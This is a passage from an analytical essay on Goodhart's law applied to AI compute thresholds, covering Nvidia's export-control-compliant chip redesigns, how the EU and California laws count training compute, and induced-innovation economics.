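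The Bank used this finding to argue for ending its direct controls on credit, which had applied more or less continuously since 1939. It reasoned that if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone could control the money supply. After the 1971 reform, banks competed hard for large deposits. At times they paid so much interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the £M3 equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, though the M1 equation kept working.

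Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, he joked that any regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

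Part of that pattern may have been due to chance. Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), mentions that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had been most stable until then. The best record among several usually owes something to chance, so the chosen measure would probably have become a little less stable even if no bank had changed its behaviour. Chance can't fully explain what happened in Britain, where banks plainly did change how they competed.

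Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, and the British episode supports him. The old equation described how banks set interest rates before a reform changed their practice. No bank earned anything from a high £M3 figure, and the borrowers who inflated it by redepositing their loans did so for the interest. The narrow reading of Lucas also requires that expectations mattered, and it is harder to say how much they did. A bank that accepted thin margins to win market share was presumably counting on a few years of freedom to use that share, but competing for deposits also made sense without any view of the future.

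A popular reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000) explains the law differently, by saying that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". On this account, if the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks will invent another that the definition doesn't cover. Most people now use "Goodhart's law" to mean this kind of gaming.

### From a footnote to a slogan

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes around the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort what it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think Campbell may have reached this conclusion before Goodhart.

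One of his examples is from the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were enormous and impossible to check, so the US military switched to counting only the bodies left on the battlefield, which was meant to give a cautious, verifiable figure. But commanders also used the count to judge battalions, and units began to treat having bodies to count as a goal in itself. Nobody's career depended on the British money figures, so they didn't have this problem.

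The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that she was adapting a formulation by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. Goodhart's remark concerned the relationship between two quantities, money and income, while Strathern's sentence mentions only one measure. A measure can fail in this way without anyone cheating, though readers tend to assume that someone has. In one of Strathern's own examples, an upper-second-class degree revealed less about any individual student as it became what everyone expected to get.

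### What gaming requires

Gaming requires a gap between what someone measures and what matters, a reward for exploiting the gap, and a person or company able to do it. It doesn't require any belief about future policy.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show this with a small model. A lender fits an equation to data from past borrowers, who had no reason to inflate their figures, and then publishes the equation. Each new applicant can inflate a figure by an amount m, at a cost of (k/2)·m², and each unit of inflation raises the applicant's predicted score by s. The applicant's best choice is to inflate by s/k, which makes the prediction too high by s²/k. If inflating is very costly, k is large and the error is close to zero. The equation fails even though the applicants have no future policy to think about, since they live for only one period and know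 the published rule.

The same holds for a developer facing a compute threshold. If leaving operations out of the count is cheap, a developer who expects the law to be repealed next year gains as much from doing it today as one who expects the law to last. Expectations matter only if evasion requires an expensive investment, such as rebuilding the training process, that would pay off over several years.

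The two mechanisms also break different parts of the forecast. The Lucas critique concerns how a laboratory combines X with K, whereas gaming can change the count without changing X or K.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimizing a proxy breaks its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four variants, most of which can occur without gaming.

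The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose an outsider estimates the training compute of many models. The true figures have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale (about a factor of three), and the estimates have random errors half that size. The models at the top of the list are there partly because their estimates were too high. If the figures and errors are normally distributed, a model with an estimate ten times the average will typically have used about 6.3 times the average. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest form to beat. Both are right, because the noise remains but a forecaster who knows the size of the errors can shrink the estimates to allow for them.

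In the extremal variant, the proxy moves outside the range where the relationship was observed. A forecaster might fit a line to models trained with 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP and extend it to 10^27, but a gentle curve can look straight over the first range and bend away from the line beyond it. The process that produces capability may also change. If developers start to devote a lot of compute to reinforcement learning after the main training run, each operation may add a different amount of capability than before, even if the line was exactly right for earlier models.

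The causal variant arises when a regulator acts on the proxy directly. A government that wants more capable models might give one laboratory ten times as many chips. With the earlier figures (a fitted slope of 15 and a b of 10), officials would expect a gain of 15 points but get 10, because they supplied the chips without the researchers and data that used to come with them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in training language models. If longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no better.

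The arithmetic of the chip gift is the same as in the export-control example, so this variant overlaps with the Lucas critique. The two examples differ in why X stays the same. A laboratory under an export control may keep its staff because it expects the control to last, whereas the officials' forecast for the chip gift would be wrong even if the laboratory never thought about policy.

The adversarial variant is the only one in which someone else, with different goals, causes the failure. Sometimes the regulator's own reward creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly invented story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred more of them. A compute threshold can work the same way. A developer has little reason to care which operations count as training until a law makes duties depend on it. If those duties start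 at 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP has a reason to move a fifth of it outside the law's definition of training.

A model's ability to game the measure also matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected no adversarial effects in its own experiments, because 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the system that scored them.

Regulators can also make a measure unreliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who simply changes the grades, which they class as causal when the teacher is in charge. *Goodhart's law* describes a milder case, in which authorities may tolerate manipulation they have noticed because they want to show that they met their own target. An agency could do the same by accepting a developer's generous reading of what counts as training. Auditing developers would not correct such leniency, nor would it correct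 errors caused by noise or by extending a trend line too far.

### A measure that developers want to keep low

In most examples of Goodhart's law, people push the measure up. Schools raise test scores and academics collect citations, while learning and good research lag behind. Under a compute threshold, a developer wants a low compute count, because its duties depend on the count. It also wants its model to be as capable as possible, so the count ends up understating the model's capability.

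A capable model is then missing from the regulator's list, and a forecaster may wrongly attribute its low compute count to better methods.

Developers can also game benchmark scores, which they want to be high. If a developer tunes a model to a well-known test, y is overstated while counted compute is understated. Both errors make models look more capable per operation than they are, so a forecaster who estimates E from such data will overestimate it.

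The computer scientist Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the American and European thresholds a lesson in Goodhart's law. She argued that the rules said so little about how to count compute that developers could easily exploit the loopholes. Her complaint was fair when she made it, before the European Commission published its guidelines in 2025.

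But much of Hooker's evidence concerns progress that would have happened without regulation. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Models of that size generally took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so their developers had no threshold to avoid. The gain came from better data and methods, perhaps with some tuning to the leaderboard. It still supports her argument that a fixed threshold will become less useful over time.

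### Ten models, three of them undercounted

A small example shows how undercounting affects a forecast. Ten models have training compute ranging from 5 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, in steps of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Efficiency and other inputs are the same for all ten, and b is 10, so each step adds 2 points. A run of 10^25 FLOP would score 50. The models' scores therefore rise from 47 to 65, and a line fitted to their actual compute has a slope of exactly 10.

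Now suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The three largest models used 1.3, 2.0 and 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Their developers move part of each run outside the legal definition, so that each model's reported compute is 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as that of the largest model below the threshold. The reported figures omit 37%, 60% and 75% of the compute used. The models and their scores are unchanged.

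A line fitted to counted compute now has a slope of 12.7. If a laboratory plans a run of 10^27 FLOP and the forecaster learns the true figure, the line for actual compute predicts a score of 70, while the line for counted compute predicts 75.3. The forecaster may also conclude that methods have improved, because the largest model scored 65 with a reported 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the compute needed for that score according to the old line, so the model appears four times as efficient as it is.

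The size and direction of the error depend on where the undercounted models fall in the range of compute. The table shows what happens when the threshold moves and the three models just above it are undercounted in the same way. In the last row, every developer leaves out half of its training run.

| Models undercounted | Fitted slope | Predicted score at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 70.0 |
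| Three just above 10^26 | 12.7 | 75.3 |
| Three just above 4 × 10^25 | 10.1 | 71.3 |
| Three just above 10^25 | 8.4 | 68.7 |
| All ten, by half | 10.0 | 73.0 |

Undercounting makes the line steeper when it occurs among the largest models and flatter when it occurs among smaller ones, but it hardly changes the slope when it occurs in the middle of the range. A forecaster who checks only whether the slope has changed would therefore miss the third and last cases, even though every forecast in them is too high.

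If scores had no noise, the gaming at 10^26 would be easy to spot, because four models would report the same compute but score 59, 61, 63 and 65. Economists call such a pile-up on the favourable side of a limit "bunching". Real scores vary by several points for many other reasons, so with only ten models a forecaster could easily mistake the pile-up for chance. If an auditor recovered the full training logs, all ten points would return to the line with a slope of 10, because the relationship between actual compute and capability never changed.

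Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician can sometimes correct for gaming without an audit. The statistician only has to move the intercept if everyone shifts a figure by the same amount, but has to change the slope if the shift grows in proportion to the true figure. The first correction works for the last row of the table, since leaving out half of every run subtracts 0.3 from every logarithm. Neither correction works for the other cases in the table. In their model, everyone manipulates because each extra unit of manipulation brings some reward, whereas a threshold rewards manipulation only by developers who would otherwise cross it. The method also requires the statistician to know what manipulation costs, and outsiders know little about the cost to a laboratory of restructuring a training run.

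### When a coarse filter can tolerate gaming

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that it matters little. Heim and Koessler, for example, see the threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Such a filter can work with an inaccurate count of compute, as long as the dangerous models still fall above the threshold.

The objection holds if the regulator sets the threshold far enough below the level that worries officials. Suppose they are worried about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. With the threshold at 10^26, the three developers in the example escape it by hiding between 37% and 75% of their training compute. With the threshold at 10^25, they would have to hide between 92% and 97%, which is much harder to arrange and conceal. The three models just above 10^25 might now be reported below the threshold instead, but officials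 were less worried about those. The filter would still catch the models that worry officials, even though a slope fitted to the same reports would be wrong, at 8.4.

Leaving that room means covering more models. If everyone reports honestly, a threshold of 10^25 covers eight of the ten models, while a threshold of 10^26 covers three. The extra coverage is tolerable if crossing the threshold means only a notification and some tests, but less so if it brings heavy duties or if the agency has too few engineers to read what it receives. Hooker points out that governments are short of such staff.

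She would replace the fixed line with a relative one, covering roughly the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several measures. A relative line would also be harder to game, though she doesn't discuss this. If every developer undercounts by the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change, so the same models are covered. A developer also can't aim just below a line whose position depends on what its competitors report. But a company may not know which duties it faces until after it has trained the model.

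Better methods also make the compute threshold less effective. If E grows threefold a year, as in the earlier example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will match a base-year model trained with 10^26 after about two years. From then on, models as capable as those that worried the officials will fall below the threshold even if developers count their compute honestly.

How much gaming a filter can tolerate also depends on the worst cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the gap between the proxy and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. When they are common enough, optimizing the proxy further can harm the goal. Their result concerns optimization in general, not legal thresholds, but similar reasoning applies. A tenfold margin is ample if no developer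 can hide more than three-quarters of a run, but even a hundredfold margin may not be enough if a few can leave out nearly everything, for instance by training a small model on the outputs of a large one whose compute the rule doesn't count.

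## Chips and models designed around a numerical limit

About a month after the first American chip controls took effect in October 2022, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that complied with them. It has since redesigned several more chips to fit revised limits. Nobody has publicly documented a comparable case for AI models, although compute thresholds give some developers a reason to design models that stay below them.

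### Two limits that applied only together

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted a chip only if it both had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips.

Processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,992. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same score. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers.

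Interconnect speed, the speed of the links between chips, matters because a large training run spreads one model across thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Chips with slow links spend more of their time waiting for those results.

The A100 was just above the performance limit and exactly at the limit on link speed, because officials had based both limits on it. Nvidia had disclosed in August 2022 that the government wanted a licence for any future chip roughly equivalent to the A100 on both measures. The rule did not cover a new chip that fell below either limit, so Nvidia lowered the link speed. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 made the same change to the faster H100. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach the limits, but an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 could not be reprogrammed in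 this way.

The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of these chips. The figures for the H20, a later design, come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published them in November 2023. Performance density became a limit that year.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What Nvidia lowered | When licensing began |
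|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Nothing | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Link speed | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Nothing | 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Link speed | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Processing performance | April 2025 |

The A800 and H800 had reduced link speed but kept their full arithmetic speed. A thousand H800s can perform as many operations in ten weeks as a thousand H100s, except for those lost while the chips wait for data, and engineers can reduce that loss by having the chips compute during some of the data transfers. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the first limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A forecaster who sharply lowered K for Chinese laboratories in late 2022 because they could no longer buy the H100 would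 have been too pessimistic about any laboratory that could get the H800.

This is a clear case of Goodhart's law in its adversarial form. Officials wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and they measured that ability with two numbers. To protect a large market, Nvidia lowered the number that mattered less. It broke no rule, and an audit would have found every figure correct.

### Performance per square millimetre

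The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link limit, so slower links no longer helped. It also redefined processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The A100 still comes to 4,992 (2 × 156 × 16). The new formula removed an ambiguity in the 2022 rule, which companies had told BIS they could calculate in several ways. That rule used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits might have counted double.

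The second new quantity was performance density:

performance density = total processing performance / applicable die area in square millimetres

BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the rule by using more, smaller chips. If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal parts, each would have a total processing performance of 3,958, below 4,800. But each part's die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4.

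The rule placed data-centre chips in two tiers. The stricter tier covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The lighter tier covered chips between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Before shipping lighter-tier chips to China, an exporter could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to hear whether BIS objected.

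Within weeks, SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China, each just outside the lighter tier. The H20's total processing performance was 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and the L2's was 1,544, against a limit of 1,600. The L20's density was about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2. Nvidia then released a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China. BIS applied only the 4,800 performance limit to chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and the new card reached about 4,707, down from 5,285 for the original.

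Four chips within 4% of a limit, all released after BIS published it, are about as clear an example of bunching as one could expect. But with the H20, unlike the H800, Nvidia gave up much of what officials wanted to restrict. It appears to have used a die as large as the H100's and disabled most of its arithmetic, and the H20 performs only 15% as many operations per second as the H100. A laboratory would need 6.7 H20s to replace one H100. With the same number of chips running for the same time, K would fall by 0.83 of a tenfold step, or about 8 points if b is 10.

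### The H20's memory

The H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, was 4,000 gigabytes per second, about a fifth higher than the H100's. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded transfers to memory from its link limit, and the 2023 chip limits didn't cover memory bandwidth either.

Memory bandwidth matters most when people use a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all of them about 57 times per second, so a single user gets at most about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 48 on the H100.

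Arithmetic is hardly a constraint in this case. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating 57 tokens per second takes about 8 trillion operations per second. The H20 can perform 296 trillion per second in 8-bit format.

The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for every user. By the same arithmetic, the H20 runs out of processing capacity at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Both figures are optimistic because they ignore the memory that each conversation takes up. The H20 was therefore good for replying quickly to a few users but poor for serving many users cheaply.

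Bandwidth also has some effect on training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones, so much of the work resembles ordinary use. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, adds that higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. An estimate of Chinese training capacity based only on processing performance would therefore understate the H20's contribution.

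Nvidia had left the H20's memory bandwidth and link speed high. When the US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, it also required one for any other chip that matched either figure or a combination of the two.

### Limits drawn above chips already on sale

The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, set limits on both processing and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the working memory attached to the chip. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate of transfer between the chip and this memory.

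BIS named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to their makers' specifications, the H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

The AMD chip is within 1% of the performance limit, closer than the H20 was to its own limit. But AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before the rule. BIS presumably set the limit just above a chip it had decided to allow, much as it set the 2022 limits just below the A100. A product close to a limit is therefore evidence of gaming only if the limit came first.

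BIS also made redesign much harder this time. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Under the earlier rules, BIS took a chip's speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

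Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both ratios are consistent with comparing a top chip, with a total processing performance of about 56,000, first with the H20 and then with the H200, although the H200 still needs a licence. A forecaster who took the estimate at face value would have multiplied the speed of each Chinese laboratory's chips by 6.7, raising the forecast by about 8 points if b is 10. But most of the H200s intended for China that year stayed in Hong Kong.

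### What the European and Californian laws count

BIS could revise its chip limits by looking at a specification sheet, but models have no such sheet, and the amount of compute attributed to a model depends on which activities one includes.

The EU AI Act defines training compute broadly. Its preamble includes all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers estimate the total, with an error margin of about 30%.

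The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to take more than 10^25 FLOP.

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. If a company uses 10^24 operations to modify another developer's model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the modified model is above the threshold. The company would probably not have a frontier developer's duties, because the law seems to define a frontier developer as one that has itself used enough compute to pass the threshold. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether a developer has to count the compute used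 to generate it.

Forecasters use a different count. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the compute behind published models, adds pre-training and post-training (everything done to the model after the main run) and leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. This omission usually makes little difference. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch considers an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Adding 25% to a model's count raises it by about 0.1 of a tenfold step, which corresponds to about 1 point if b is 10.

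Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", makes a much larger difference. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. According to Epoch, most current policies count only the compute used to train the student. If b is 10, a student that matched its teacher with 3% of the compute would lie about 15 points above the fitted line. The forecaster would attribute a thirtyfold gain in efficiency to the student's methods, although much of the compute behind its score had been used to train the teacher.

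Developers distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, as Meta did with the smaller Llama 4 models. So the compute count would be incomplete even if no law used it.

### Arguments over the accounting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) examine these ambiguities in more detail in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Some computation isn't strictly necessary for the finished model, such as the many multiplications by zero in common training methods. Some happens outside the final run, such as preparing data and training teacher models. Developers also train several versions of a model and discard most of them. Casper and colleagues would count all of this computation because it is part of how developers produce capable models.

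Casper and colleagues criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions and repeated calculations. They think this would let developers omit much of their work. Both sides have an interest in how the count is defined. The Forum's members would have to obey the rules. One of the paper's authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, and the other two had funding from it.

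For forecasters, a count that leaves out the compute used in failed experiments may track capability more closely than one that includes it, even if a law that used the narrower count would be easier to exploit. Failed experiments may teach a laboratory something, but the compute they use varies with luck and with how the laboratory works.

Casper and colleagues would not count compute used only to reduce risks to society, since counting it would penalize developers for safety training. They admit that such work is hard to separate from work that also makes a model more capable. They would also exclude the compute behind open models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because outsiders often can't find out how much was used. That exemption would need limits, or developers could claim it for their own work.

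They also point out that developers can spend money to use less compute. Generating training data with models is cheap but takes a lot of computation, which a developer can avoid by paying more for data written by people. X then rises and K falls. A forecast based on compute alone would be too low, even though the developer's compute count would be accurate.

Casper and colleagues' main example of misleading accounts is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said cost less than $6 million to train. They object that this figure omits the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. This is a fair warning about headline figures but weak evidence of gaming, because DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and no legal duty depended on it. DeepSeek later said that turning V3's base model into the released version of R1 cost only $294,000.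 But V3 learned from an earlier, internal version of R1 whose cost was never published, so outsiders can't tell how large the omission was.

### Reasoning training

Even a complete count assumes that all training operations are equally useful. In a 2025 article with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch argues that this assumption has failed since developers began training models to reason. This training is a form of post-training, largely reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, so a simple total worked reasonably well.

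Epoch compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 in its "high" setting. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch thinks the extra training for o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A tenth more compute is 0.04 of a tenfold step, which would add 0.4 points if b is 10.

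The comparison has two weaknesses. Epoch is guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either. o1 also uses much more compute on each answer, which raises its scores but isn't counted as training compute. Epoch's other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, is better documented. It scored about 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

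In the equation, these gains appear as a jump in E, and nobody knows whether further reinforcement learning will bring similar ones. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep up that pace for long, because if it started at a tenth of pre-training compute, it would catch up within about half a year, and its growth would then depend on how quickly laboratories could get more chips.

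Epoch also mentions gains that need no training compute, such as those from giving a model access to web search or a coding environment. All the changes it describes could happen without developers responding to regulation. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch still sees compute as a useful first filter, since the most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute.

### No known case of avoidance

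No developer has publicly admitted to changing a model to stay below a compute threshold, and no regulator or journalist appears to have documented a case. Casper and colleagues argue that developers would have a strong incentive to game loose rules for counting compute, but they don't claim that any developer has done so to avoid a legal duty. No published study appears to have found models bunched just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

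Some large developers have not tried to avoid the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, a month after the EU adopted the AI Act. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. Other models are below it for unrelated reasons. DeepSeek-V3's published size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek had limited access to chips, which gave it a strong reason to economize regardless of EU rules.

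The rewards for staying under a limit also differ between chips and models. If an Nvidia chip exceeded a limit, Nvidia could lose most of that chip's sales in China. A model developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties but can still sell its model. For a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, taking on those duties is probably much better than releasing a weaker model.

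But avoidance would be hard to detect because most developers no longer publish their training compute, whereas anyone can compare the H20's specifications with the rule. Suppose outside estimates have a typical error of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, as in the earlier example. Estimates for a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then often fall anywhere between about 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Errors of that size would make a cluster of models just below the 10^25 threshold appear spread across both sides of it. Testing for avoidance would require the developers' own figures for many models, and the European Commission doesn't publish the estimates that providers send it.

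### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used far more training compute than the one before, but in a separate analysis that September, Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Epoch's estimates for both models are rough.

If Epoch is right, a forecast based on compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Epoch argues that OpenAI could get more from reasoning training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Scaling up reasoning training further would have taken time, and competitors were releasing strong models of their own. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, and OpenAI's prices suggest that this was another commercial motive. It charged outside developers $75 per million input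 tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5.

Regulation is a poor explanation for GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was almost certainly well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the reduction would not have spared OpenAI any duties under EU law. No law in force when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, since Trump had revoked Biden's executive order and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. OpenAI might have expected the Californian law, but avoiding its reporting duties would hardly have justified holding back the company's main product.

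Epoch expected the fall in compute to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually need larger training runs to improve its models further. If OpenAI had released the same two models a year later, with SB 53 in force, an outsider could easily have mistaken GPT-5's lower compute for an attempt to avoid the law.

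## Induced innovation: how scarcity redirects research

The laboratories and chipmakers described so far responded to regulation by changing what they bought or built. A shortage can also change what researchers work on. The British economist John Hicks made this argument about labour in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. He thought a rise in the relative price of one input would prompt inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". If wages rose, inventors would design more labour-saving machines. Hicks called these inventions "induced" and called those that would have appeared anyway "autonomous".

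The Australian economist Wilfred Salter objected in 1960 that firms have no reason to care which input they save. A firm whose wage bill has risen wants lower total costs, so it gains as much from a dollar saved on machinery as from a dollar saved on labour. It will also already have cut its workforce to the point where the last worker is worth the new wage.

Charles Kennedy, a British economist, answered in 1964 that a firm has to choose among possible savings. In his model, research can yield a large saving in one input or a moderate saving in each of two, and the possible combinations form an "innovation possibility frontier". For a laboratory that spends a share s of its budget on compute, research then lowers total cost by

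cost reduction = s·e + (1 − s)·x

where e is the percentage cut in the compute it needs and x is the percentage cut in everything else. Suppose the frontier is e² + x² = 100, so the laboratory can save 10% of one input or about 7% of both. If compute takes half the budget, the best choice is to save 7.1% of each. If compute takes 80%, the best choice is to save 9.7% of compute and 2.4% of the rest. The laboratory would welcome either saving, as Salter said, but a larger compute bill makes research on compute pay better.

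Kennedy's answer depends on compute's share of the budget, which doesn't always rise with the price, because a laboratory might cut its purchases so far that it spends less on compute than before. Kennedy also took the frontier as given. The American economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that the theory was therefore little advance, since it still did not explain where new technology came from.

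### Price and market size

Daron Acemoglu's answer was to model inventors who work for profit. His paper, Acemoglu (2002), *Directed Technical Change*, identifies two effects of scarcity on what they choose to invent. The economist Walker Hanlon gives a compact version of the model in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014). An inventor pays a fixed cost to design a machine that works with one particular input, patents the design, and sells the machines to producers. The design is worth

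V = β·p^(1/α)·Z / r

Here Z is the quantity of the input in use, p is the price of the goods that producers make with it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants.

A shortage lowers Z, so the inventor sells fewer machines. Acemoglu calls this the market-size effect, and it discourages research on the scarce input. But the shortage also raises p, the price of the goods made with that input, so a machine that gets more out of the input becomes more valuable to producers. This is the price effect, and it is close to what Hicks had in mind.

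The balance between them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the relative price of an input rises by 1%, producers cut their use of it relative to other inputs by about σ percent. The table shows what the basic version of the model predicts if the supply of compute halves relative to other inputs. The price and spending columns show the effects before inventors respond, and the last column shows the long-run result.

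| σ | Relative price of compute | Relative spending on compute | Relative productivity of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high | 1.41 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high | 0.5 times as high |

When σ is below one, producers can't easily do without the scarce input, so they pay much more for it and inventors work on making it more productive. Producers switch to the alternative when σ is above one, and inventors work on improving that instead. In both cases research goes where producers spend more, as in Kennedy's model. Hicks's prediction therefore holds only for inputs that are hard to replace.

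### The elasticity for compute

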